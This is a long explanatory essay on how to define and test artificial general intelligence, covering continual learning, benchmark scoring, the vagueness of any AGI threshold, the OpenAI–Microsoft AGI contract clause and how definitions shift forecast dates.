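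One danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on something new gets worse at what it could do before. A bookkeeping system that learned new expense rules but forgot how to do payroll would be little improvement. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) gives catastrophic forgetting as one reason to doubt that models like GPT would become AGI.

Training can also reinforce mistakes. In Karpathy's example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem and three reach the correct answer. Reinforcement learning then strengthens every step of those three attempts, including any wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields only one bit of information, whether the answer was right or wrong. A person would review her solution and decide which parts had been a good idea.

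| Where the learning goes | What persists | Main cost | Common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Nothing after the session | Memory for every token | A very full window; habits from training |
| Stored notes | Text | Writing and searching | Missing or outdated notes; skills nobody can write down |
| Weights | The new behaviour | Examples, computation and usually engineers | Loss of older skills; wrong lessons |

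### Why GPT-5 got zero for memory storage

Hendrycks and colleagues scored both GPT-4 and GPT-5 at 0 out of 10 for long-term memory storage. They divide this ability into linking unrelated things (4 points), remembering the gist of events and stories (3 points) and remembering things exactly (3 points).

In a typical test, the system reads a 3,000-word story with several characters and has to answer questions about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In others, it has to match faces to names, recite a limerick or use a cipher that somebody taught it earlier. One test checks whether the system, after a user has asked for the Oxford comma, still uses it without a reminder after a week's worth of other experiences.

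In all of these tests, the questions must come in a new session, so that the system can't reread the material in its context window, and external tools such as internet search must be off. GPT-5's weights don't change between sessions, so under these rules it has nowhere to keep the story. Its score of zero therefore follows almost entirely from how the model works, and any model with fixed weights would get the same score, however clever it was.

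The right score for a model with its harness is less clear. Internet search is an external tool, but a notes file that belongs to the product could just as well count as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues want testers to ignore how a memory works and look only at how well the system keeps track of information over time. By that standard, a system that found the limerick in its notes would have remembered it.

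Notes would make some of these tests trivial. A computer that wrote down a phone number can easily recite it two days later, which is fairly hard for a person without notes. Other tests would still be difficult. A description in words won't help much in recognizing one voice among several, and a system can't follow a preference unprompted unless it checks its notes without being told to. The score of zero therefore seems right for the model alone but too low for a product with a good memory feature.

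Hendrycks and colleagues would probably disagree. They think retrieval covers up two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting, updatable memory of its own experiences. They don't consider looking up facts in a database a substitute for such a memory. But the do-or-learn definition doesn't specify where a system must keep what it learns, so under it the objection matters only if a system relying on notes fails at some task that a person could learn.

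### Whether an AGI needs continual learning

Patel thinks there are a great many such tasks. In his June 2025 essay, he argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and that raw intelligence matters less. Language models don't improve this way, so even one that beats the average person on its first day will fall behind a person who has been in the job for six months.

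His evidence was the more than a hundred hours he had spent building tools to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, all short tasks with text as both input and output. He rated the models 5 out of 10 and kept hiring people, because he could tell a person what was wrong and see her improve. By February 2026, he rated models 7 out of 10 at choosing clips, but he still complained that they didn't improve with feedback as a person would.

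The argument doesn't depend on one podcaster's tools, which are a small sample. A developer can train a model on video editing in general, but not on the tastes of an audience that doesn't exist yet, or on a boss nobody has met. Whoever does the job has to learn these things while doing it. If T includes tasks like "work for this firm for a year", a system needs some way to retain what it learns for a year.

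By December 2025, Patel had turned the argument into a dilemma, which *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025) (2025)* reproduces. AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He reasoned that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't.

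The first half draws its conclusion too quickly, because spending on advance training isn't good evidence that developers expect models to be poor learners. A company might train a model on Excel in advance because millions of customers will use it for that, even if the model could learn Excel by itself in a week. Schools teach children arithmetic for much the same reason, although an employer could do it later. The second half is stronger, at least for the do-or-learn definition, since no developer can train a model in advance for everything a person could learn.

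The main reply came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who told Patel in February 2026 that training already gives models far broader knowledge than any person has. He said models also learn from their context window, though this learning is a little weaker and shorter-term than what people do on the job. A window of a million tokens can hold text that would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought training and in-context learning together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would probably get most of the way there.

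His best example was programming. A new engineer may need six months to learn a company's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context window and start work. He said that unfamiliarity with the code wasn't among the main complaints he saw about Claude Code. Patel answered that programming is a special case, because the code itself is a written record of nearly everything an engineer has to know, and few other jobs leave such a record.

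They also disagreed about how far the context window can grow. Patel pointed out that it went from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 128,000 in GPT-4 Turbo by 2023 but had stayed in roughly the same range since, and that models got worse when it was very full. Amodei regarded this as an engineering problem. He said that a model trained on short texts may perform worse when customers use it on long ones, and that the remedy is to train it on long ones. He added that Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

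Amodei sells these models, which is a reason to discount his optimism somewhat, but he isn't alone in this view. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wasn't convinced that continual learning is a separate barrier either. He thought developers could imitate it much better than they had so far if they put more effort into memory. The ARC-AGI-3 results give this some support, since GPT-6 Astra scored far higher with the harness that handled its reasoning and history better. That support is limited, though, because the games last minutes and Patel was talking about months.

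Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, took a different view in a reply to Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He thought that people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could work the same way. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own results reliably and at learning a lot from each result, but that these were differences of degree and were shrinking. For Patel's own podcast tasks, he guessed that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough if somebody offered it as an easy-to-use feature.

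Amodei and Patel are partly answering different questions. Amodei was mostly concerned with whether models can do enough to earn trillions of dollars and transform science, which they might do without learning everything a person can. The do-or-learn definition requires a system to be able to do or learn anything a person can. Notes and long context windows look sufficient for facts, preferences and any procedure that somebody can describe. They look much weaker for perceptual and motor skills, which a learner improves through practice without being able to explain how. To meet the definition, a system with fixed weights would need to have those skills already, including playing the saxophone.

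Continual learning will probably come in stages, as Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in December 2025. He compared it to learning in the context window, which GPT-3 could do a little of in 2020 and developers have been improving ever since. A tester will therefore have to decide how long a skill must last. It would be fair to require a system to keep a skill about as long as a person would with the same amount of use. Most adults who learned French at school have forgotten much of it, and a surgeon who spends five years away from the operating theatre needs retraining.

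### What counts as unaided

Taken literally, "unaided" would exclude almost all human learning. The woman learning Finnish had a textbook, and the teenager learning to drive had help from somebody in the passenger seat. Even a self-taught pianist relies on music other people wrote. Burnell and colleagues define learning as acquiring knowledge or skill through experience, study or instruction, so being taught is an ordinary way to learn.

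Voss and Jovanović drew a more useful line, between help from a programmer and help from a teacher. They complained that AI had come to depend on "external intelligence", the ingenuity of the programmer who gets a system to do a task, when the aim had been to build systems with intelligence of their own. But their list of ways in which an AGI should learn includes imitation and instruction.

This suggests the rule that a system may have any help a human learner could have, but nobody may redesign or retrain it for the task. A driving instructor can explain braking to a machine as she would to a teenager, but the machine's developers shouldn't adjust its internal connections, since nobody could do that to the teenager. By this rule, a model that learns Excel from the manual has taught itself, but one that learns it because a company built a practice environment for it has not.

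Learning a skill involves several jobs, and a system might manage some of them alone and not others.

**Choosing what to learn.** A learner has to notice what she can't do. Patel's video editors improved partly because they spotted small things themselves and thought about what his audience liked. Developers usually choose what a language model learns. Patel imagined a model that could work out which skill it lacked from a general comment, such as "the pacing is off", and then generate its own practice problems. He thought this sounded really hard.

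Finding material is probably the part of learning that current systems do best. Amodei described how a future AI video editor might prepare for the job by watching earlier interviews, reading what people wrote about them online, reviewing past edits and asking the staff questions. All of that depends on operating a computer reliably. He recalled that models' scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter.

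Software can practise programming or mathematics thousands of times at little cost, but it can't practise comforting frightened patients that way. Greenblatt expected developers to make up for slow learning by using far more computation and data than a person gets, and by copying what one system learns to all the others. Whether the definition allows this depends on the learning budget.

Judging its own success may be the hardest part for a system to do alone. Maths answers can be checked against a known solution and programs can be run against tests, but a video edit has no comparable check. If a system trains on its own judgements, any mistake in them gets worse with practice. For example, an editing system that overestimates how much viewers like fast cuts will reward itself for using them and make more of them. Greenblatt therefore wanted self-assessment that stays accurate even when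 the system is optimising for a high score on it.

People aren't especially good at judging their own work either. Patel mentioned a study in which experienced programmers felt that AI tools had made them more productive, though their output had fallen by about 20%. But customers, colleagues and bosses can tell people at work when they are wrong, and the rule above allows a machine to use that feedback too.

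### Learning a job and then doing it

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposed the Turing-AGI Test, which allows a system this kind of help. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, has a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. An AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

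The judge can choose any job that a person could do remotely, and doesn't reveal it in advance. Ng thought this was the main advantage over ordinary benchmarks, because developers end up adjusting their models to any fixed set of questions, even if only indirectly. The human subject also gets the same training as the machine, which makes the comparison fair.

A job like this involves all six kinds of learning that Burnell and colleagues think an AGI should be capable of. A new call-centre operator might use them as follows:

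- Concept formation: she comes to recognize the type of caller who is about to cancel.
- Associative learning: she connects a certain error message with a certain model of router.
- Reinforcement learning: she stops making a joke that annoys people.
- Observational learning: she listens to an experienced colleague handle a complaint.
- Procedural learning: she gets faster at the booking software by using it.
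- Language learning: she picks up the company's jargon.

ARC-AGI-3 covers only some of this list. Its players form concepts and learn from the consequences of their moves, but nobody demonstrates a game for them, and the games contain no language.

Ng's test also has gaps. A system already trained on thousands of call-centre manuals could pass without learning much, so the judge would do better to invent a product and some odd company rules. A few days is also too short to show whether the learning lasts. At 30,000 tokens a day, a week of written work easily fits in a large context window, so a system could pass and then lose everything it had learned when the session closed. To check for this, the judge could end the session and test the subject again a month later.

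The judge also does much of the teaching, since she decides what the subject should learn and provides the material and feedback. In a harder version, she would state only the goal, for instance that the subject will be answering calls about this product in five days, and leave the preparation to the subject. Many people would find that difficult, so the human professionals would have to take this version too.

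### When a model trains a better model

A system might also do the developers' part of the work itself. Suppose a model that can't identify birds by their song gathers recordings, writes a training program and produces a new model that can, all without human help. It's not obvious whether the old model has taught itself anything.

If the new model is a separate program and the old one still can't tell a thrush from a blackbird, then only the new model has learned, just as only the daughter learns when a mother teaches her a piece that the mother can't play. But the old model could send every recording to the new one and use its answer, or the new one could take over the old one's place, memories and other skills. In either case, the whole system can now do something it couldn't do before. This seems to meet Adams and colleagues' condition that an AGI itself make any changes to its structure.

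Training a new model can count as self-teaching if the new model becomes part of the same system, the older abilities survive, and people give no more help than a human learner would get. The learning budget also applies. A keen birdwatcher might learn the common birdsongs in a spring or two, while the new model might need more recordings than she could hear in a lifetime.

AI research is a job that people do, so it belongs to T, but it is also a way of acquiring other skills. A system that could do AI research as well as people might, with enough money and computing power, train new models for many tasks that it couldn't yet do. That one skill could then satisfy much of the learning clause. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" separately from AGI, as a system that can carry out all of AI research and development and create markedly more advanced systems without human input. They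 say that some types of powerful AI could arrive before or after AGI.

In February 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up work at Anthropic by perhaps 15 to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier, and he expected the figure to keep rising. A speed-up of that size suggests that people were still doing most of the work of building new models.

To train its own replacement, a system would have to choose which weakness to work on and judge whether the new model was better, as well as do the engineering. If it accepted a bad result, the mistake would carry over into the next model.

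## In what sense the line is arbitrary

To apply the do-or-learn definition, somebody has to choose the tasks, the people for comparison, the pass mark, the learning budget and how long a skill must last. It's tempting to conclude that any line between AGI and other AI is arbitrary. People who say so may mean any of four things:

- Ability grows by degrees, so no single step turns a system that isn't an AGI into one that is. A system that can learn 71 of 100 tasks is barely different from one that can learn 70.
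- Somebody simply has to pick a number. Nothing about driving makes 20 hours the right learning budget and 25 hours the wrong one.
- Rival definitions measure different quantities. If one counts the jobs a system can do and another measures how fast it learns, the same system can pass one and fail the other.
- Whoever sets the line may profit from where it falls. For years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made valuable rights depend on whether OpenAI had built an AGI.

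These complaints need different answers. More precise wording can remove vagueness, for example, but it does nothing about a conflict of interest.

### Growth by degrees

The complaint about degrees is a version of the sorites paradox, which is named after the Greek word for a heap and probably goes back to the philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap doesn't make it one. If we repeat that step often enough, we can conclude that a million grains aren't a heap, which is false. Each step looks fine, so it's hard to say where the argument goes wrong.

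The AGI version starts with a system that can't learn anything and adds one task at a time. If one more task never turns a system into an AGI, then a system that can learn everything a human can isn't an AGI either.

Philosophers disagree about how to answer the paradox, but few conclude that there are no heaps. Timothy Williamson argued in *Vagueness* (1994) that a vague word has a sharp boundary that we can't know. Kit Fine proposed in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) that a statement is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on every one, and borderline if the answer varies. On Fine's view the paradox fails because each precise version of "heap" has a grain that turns a non-heap into a heap, though the grain differs between versions.

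His approach suits AGI quite well. Every reasonable definition of the term excludes Deep Blue and includes a system that could learn every human job, sport and language as quickly as a person. These cases are clear even if people disagree about the systems in between.

The do-or-learn definition is less exposed to the paradox than most, because "anything" means every task in T, so a system that can neither do nor learn even one of them does not qualify. It may still be unclear whether comforting the dying belongs in T, or whether a halting conversation in Finnish counts as speaking the language. A definition that requires less than "anything", as most published ones do, also has to specify how much less.

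In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Its exact borders start to matter to a driver only as she gets close. If she is leaving Denver, she can head west without deciding whether Santa Cruz counts as part of the Bay Area. But if she has promised to phone when she arrives, and her route goes through Santa Cruz, she eventually has to decide.

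The comparison explains why vague definitions did little harm for decades. In the days of Deep Blue and Watson, every serious definition classified every existing system the same way. Definitions now disagree about the best systems, so the borders of at least some definitions have started to matter. But the comparison only works if everybody is driving to roughly the same place. People who disagree about whether Santa Cruz is in the Bay Area still agree that San Francisco is, whereas people who define AGI by wages may have a different goal in mind from people who define it by learning speed.

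### Numbers that somebody has to choose

"At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults" is a definite standard once testers have a sample of adults and a way to rank them. The complaint is that the choice of 50 is arbitrary, because no fact makes it a better cutoff than 45 or 60.

The age of majority is arbitrary in the same sense. In most countries a person becomes a legal adult at 18, though people don't suddenly mature on that birthday, and some 16-year-olds have better judgement than some 30-year-olds. A court could assess each person's maturity, but that would be slow and expensive, and the result would depend on who did the assessing. A birthday is easy to check, and the law sets the age before anyone knows whom it will help or hurt.

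Somebody has to stipulate the exact number, but only some numbers are defensible. Legal adulthood could reasonably begin at 17, 18 or 19, but not at 5 or 50. Similarly, testers could reasonably allow a machine 20 or 25 hours of driving practice, but a learning budget of 20,000 hours would defeat the purpose of comparing it with a human learner.

The law also sets different ages for different purposes, such as driving, voting and buying alcohol. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes a similar point about AGI. A definition might be used to settle public disputes, provide a shared vocabulary, support forecasts or trigger safety precautions. A line that triggers precautions should come early, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger, but a line that ends somebody's contractual rights shouldn't produce false alarms at all. So there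 may be no single best pass mark, even for people who agree about everything else.

However, the comparison with age is limited because general ability has no agreed scale. Everyone measures age the same way, and a 17-year-old will reach 18 on the same scale she has been on since birth.

### Definitions that measure different quantities

Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI by what each one counts as success, which produces five families plus a position that rejects the whole exercise. Two definitions that both mention "human level" belong in different families if one counts completed tasks and the other measures how efficiently a system learns.

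The paper then examines which families would support the claim that existing generative AI systems are already AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. No one made the claim in those words. Aguilera Briones put it together from arguments that circulated between 2023 and 2025, and judged it on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| What counts as success | Main example | Verdict on the claim |
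|---|---|---|
| Performing tasks | The popular idea that beating people at writing, coding and analysis is enough | Can pass, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacing workers | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence of broad replacement |
| Reaching a level on a scale | Morris and colleagues | Fails; the systems rank as "Emerging" |
| Matching a profile of mental abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | Fails |
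| Learning efficiently | Chollet | Fails |
| Nothing, because no single definition is possible or desirable | Critics of the concept | No verdict |

The claim can pass under only one family. Aguilera Briones traces much of its appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult", which Hendrycks and colleagues also use. Their framework requires a system to match such an adult across all ten abilities, while the claim only requires it to beat one at many separate tasks, which whoever makes the claim can choose. The shared phrase therefore makes the claim sound as if it meets the stricter standard.

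Aguilera Briones worked alone in choosing the definitions, scoring them and applying them to the claim, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other people would reach the same scores. The main result is that a claim about hand-picked tasks can pass only under the task-performance family of definitions. This follows partly from the paper's description of that family as one that lets the claimant pick the tasks.

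Some of the verdicts may be out of date too. For learning efficiency, the paper relies on the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition, which solved 24% of the private puzzles. The leading commercial models weren't entered, so this is weak evidence about them, even for 2025. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, at least with OpenAI's memory features. A supporter of Chollet's definition could still reject the claim, but would need a different reason.

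Aguilera Briones thinks the leading definitions of AGI differ in what they measure, so more evidence about what systems can do won't by itself end the dispute. If three people disagree about a building's height, a better tape measure will settle the matter. But if one measured its height, another its floor area and the third its price, better instruments won't make their numbers agree.

The line seems arbitrary in that someone has to choose which quantity to measure. Once they have, whether a system reaches the line is a factual question. The do-or-learn definition accepts either of two quantities, tasks performed or skills acquired, so supporters of a definition based on only one of them may not accept its verdicts.

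### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, January 2026) tries to establish a stronger claim mathematically, that "this system is an AGI" is undefined, rather than false, until someone specifies a family of tasks, a way of measuring performance, a resource budget and a task distribution. The do-or-learn condition already includes the first three, as T, the required standard and B. It doesn't include the task distribution, μ, which gives the probability of each task coming up, so that common tasks can count for more than rare ones.

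Majumdar then lists nine requirements for AGI, including adapting to a new task, benefiting from earlier tasks, coping with small changes and staying within rules. The most important for the proofs is breadth:

**P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn at random from μ**

Π(τ, A; B) is the score of system A on task τ within budget B. The formula requires A to score at least θ on a random task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted failure rate. If δ is 5%, A must succeed on tasks that make up at least 95% of the total weight.

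The first main theorem shows that the verdict can change when μ changes. A system that does one task well and another badly passes if μ contains only the first task and fails if μ contains only the second. The theorem is correct but modest. Counting wages instead of jobs had the same effect in the example of office and manual workers.

In another theorem, Majumdar mixes a task that the system can't do into μ until the system no longer meets the breadth requirement. Majumdar concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can destroy a system's AGI status, but the theorem doesn't show this, because it covers only changes larger than δ. Suppose that a system has to succeed 95% of the time and succeeds 99% of the time. Mixing in 1% of an impossible task lowers its success rate to about 98%, which is still a pass. It takes slightly more than 4% to make the system fail. A tiny change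 is enough only if the system was already on the line, which is true of any pass mark.

A proof about robustness contains a similar slip. It works only if the permitted failure rate is zero, but the requirement allows some failures.

The do-or-learn definition doesn't depend on μ, because a system that can do or learn everything in T meets it regardless of which tasks come up most often. Majumdar considers a worst-case standard like this and sets it aside, partly because adding one hard task to the family can reverse the verdict. But one of the paper's theorems, which Majumdar takes to rule out a definition independent of μ, actually supplies one. For a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest average score across all distributions equals its score on its worst task, so a system that reaches the pass mark on that task reaches it under every distribution.

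That definition would be extremely demanding, and it would still depend on T, the pass mark and B. So the paper is still right, more broadly, that nobody can say whether a system is an AGI without specifying which tasks count and what resources it may use.

The paper claims that no computer program can certify AGI, which would mean that an AI system couldn't certify itself or an improved successor. The claim rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has the property.

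The difficulty behind Rice's theorem comes from programs that may run forever, since a tester can never be sure that a program that hasn't answered yet won't answer eventually. Majumdar's systems, however, have to work within a time budget. If T contains 100 tasks and each has a limit of one day, a tester can run the system on all of them within 100 days. Systems that behave randomly need repeated runs, and a tester who can only sample from a huge set of tasks will get an estimate with some error, but these are ordinary measurement problems. Even where Rice's theorem applies, it only rules out a method that is right about every possible program, and a tester usually wants to know about one particular program.

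### Whether the line marks anything important

Some critics argue that even if the line is precise, crossing it wouldn't be a milestone. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb. Everyone who saw the explosion knew that the bomb worked, and it affected the course of a war within weeks. Observers wouldn't know that a system had become AGI, the critics argue, because no particular level of ability stands out from those just below it. Little would change immediately, either, because a new technology affects the economy only as firms reorganize around it, train their staff and build products with it, which took decades with electricity and computers.

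On this view, a company's announcement that it had built an AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but definitions describe the system, and its effects depend heavily on how people use it. We might only know in hindsight which system was the important one.

The argument is persuasive about sudden effects but less so about the speed of adoption, at least for a system that meets the do-or-learn definition. Such a system could learn a firm's procedures, redesign its own products and train the staff, which is some of the work that slowed the spread of earlier technologies. It couldn't pass new laws or make people trust it, so adoption might still take years. A line can also be useful even if nothing dramatic happens at the crossing, as with an eighteenth birthday.

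In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise a different objection, that AGI is a bad goal for the field. They argue that the term makes researchers appear to agree on an aim when they don't, and makes choices about which abilities matter seem neutral and technical. They also argue that it lets developers put off deciding what a system is for, since a general system is supposedly for everything. They want researchers to choose more specific goals, accept that many goals are worthwhile, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

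They may well be right, and their point about hidden values applies to the do-or-learn definition too. Whoever leaves plumbing or comforting the dying out of T has judged which human abilities are important, which is a reason to make the choice openly. Researchers could still test systems against the do-or-learn condition without aiming to build one that meets it, just as a doctor can measure a patient's weight without thinking that weight should be the main goal of the patient's life.

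### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had a practical reason to draw the line, because a clause in their agreement would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from that announcement onwards.

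The 2019 contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. Like the charter, it therefore left unclear which humans to compare with and how to count the work.

A later agreement in 2023 reportedly added the $100 billion profit test that Hendrycks and colleagues criticized. As Willison recounts, the news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the figure was the maximum total profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, and that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate it. The test made commercial sense, because Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI was in a position to pay it in full. But it was less precise than it looked, because a system "able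 to generate" $100 billion needn't have earned any of it yet, so somebody would have had to predict its profits.

For most of this period, OpenAI had the power to decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI held this power alone, and that Microsoft was said to be worried about a premature declaration. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration, and Microsoft from a late one or none at all. The definition was so loose that OpenAI could have made a self-serving declaration without saying anything clearly false, though this doesn't show that it would have made a dishonest one.

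OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure in October 2025 so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify OpenAI's declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI, according to Microsoft (2025). The stakes were lower in one respect, because Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI, Fortune reported.

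A lot of money still depended on the verdict. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft's share of OpenAI's product revenue was 20%, or $2 billion on every $10 billion of sales.

The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, but the experts would still have had to decide what "most" work means under the charter's wording, or forecast earnings under the profit test. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement, which Willison quotes, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged.

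Two months later the companies replaced the arrangement. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and The Irish Times and The Decoder reported that the companies had dropped it.

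Aguilera Briones, who uses the clause as a case study, points out that it isn't clear from the published terms why the companies changed them, or whether the expert panel still has any role. There is some evidence about Microsoft's motive from an unnamed person familiar with its position, who told The Irish Times that "we gave up exclusivity in return for certainty", and that Microsoft no longer had to fear OpenAI triggering the clause.

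The new terms between OpenAI and Microsoft rely on stipulated dates and amounts. Nothing about AI makes 2030 the right year for the payments to stop or 2032 the right year for the licence to end. Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks*, citing a report by The Information, puts the cap on payments at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion in sales at a 20% share. These numbers are at least as arbitrary as a percentile of skilled adults, but both companies can check whether a date has passed or a total has been reached, and neither can bring the date forward by making an announcement. The AGI clause caused trouble because its test was unclear and, until the panel was introduced, one of the interested parties applied it.

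In July 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had revised their partnership again, but Microsoft had already given up its exclusive rights in April. Under the terms OpenAI has published, neither the licence nor the payments now depend on whether anyone has built an AGI.

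## How the choice of line moves forecast dates

OpenAI and Microsoft could replace their AGI clause with calendar dates because they only had to agree on when the payments would stop. A forecaster can't do that, because she is trying to predict the date and needs to know what has to happen by then.

Some forecasts don't say what would count as AGI. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, made nine predictions in October 2026, and the last was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), objected that the prediction didn't define AGI. Benaich is otherwise more careful than most. He grades his own predictions each year, and he scored the previous ten as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. If a prediction has several conditions, he grades it on all of them. But "AGI 2027" has no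 conditions, so whoever grades it will have to choose a definition of AGI after seeing which systems exist.

### Two questions with similar names

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, attaches detailed conditions to its two main questions about AGI, one about the first "weakly general" AI system and the other about the first "general" one. The conditions below for the weak question come from *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early Metaculus version without "weakly" in the title. Those for the general question come from *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on Manifold, a site where people bet play money.

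| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test like the one for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to | Score 90% on average, and at least 75% on every subject, on a set of questions by Hendrycks and others |
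| Reach the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college admission exam, from pictures of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, with one attempt at each |
| Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using robotic hands or something similar |

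In both cases, one system must meet all four conditions. It must also be able to do things like explain its answer to an exam question, so four specialized programs joined together don't qualify.

The *Montezuma's Revenge* condition is a learning clause with a limit of 100 hours. The exam condition also limits learning, since the training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, but developers can use any number of other maths problems. As with the ARC games, neither condition controls for what the system already knows, for example from a guide to *Montezuma's Revenge* in its training data.

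The general question sets no limit on practice, so a developer could train a robot on ten thousand model cars before the demonstration. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model, unable to create new capabilities for itself, might satisfy the question. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, though with very little play money at stake.

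The "weak" question is closer to the learning clause, and the "general" question is closer to the doing clause. A system could meet all the conditions of the "general" question and still fail the "weak" one because it learned video games too slowly.

On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. Forecasters gave even odds that weakly general AI would arrive between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029, and that general AI would arrive between March 2028 and October 2036. The first range can start a month before the forecast because the official arrival date is the day the successful system is first publicly described, even if the judges approve it later. Forecasters therefore thought there was roughly a one in four chance that a suitable system had already been announced.

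Requiring all four conditions makes the dates later than requiring any one of them. If each had an 80% chance of being met by 2030, and the chances were independent, the chance of all four would be 41%. One difficult condition can also delay the whole set. The 2030 median may largely be a forecast about robots, since the other three general conditions involve the kind of work that language models already do well.

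### Beating every worker

AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, uses much stricter lines. It defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. In the 2023 survey, according to Aguilera Briones, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, but full automation didn't reach a 50% chance until 2116. In AI Impacts' next survey, published in September 2026, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2042.

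The 69-year gap between the task and occupation dates in the 2023 survey is hard to defend. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation too. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not employers use them. Perhaps people imagine separate chores when they read "task" and a whole surgeon or teacher when they read "occupation". Since both dates come from the same survey, the wording probably caused the gap, but it seems to have changed how people thought about the future more than what they were forecasting.

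The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) in April and May 2026. In Lee's summary of the panel's definition, an AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human's cost. Other accounts of the survey give a higher line, with "every mainly non-physical occupation" in place of 90% of the work. A system only as good as the typical accountant, lawyer and programmer would fail under either version.

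The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, both on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put the median chance of that at 80%, counting AGI as real if most of the panel agreed that it existed. Someone who held the experts' median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), so her date for even odds would be later. The Metaculus dates don't have this condition. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) instead included a 2.3% chance that the system would arrive after 2200.

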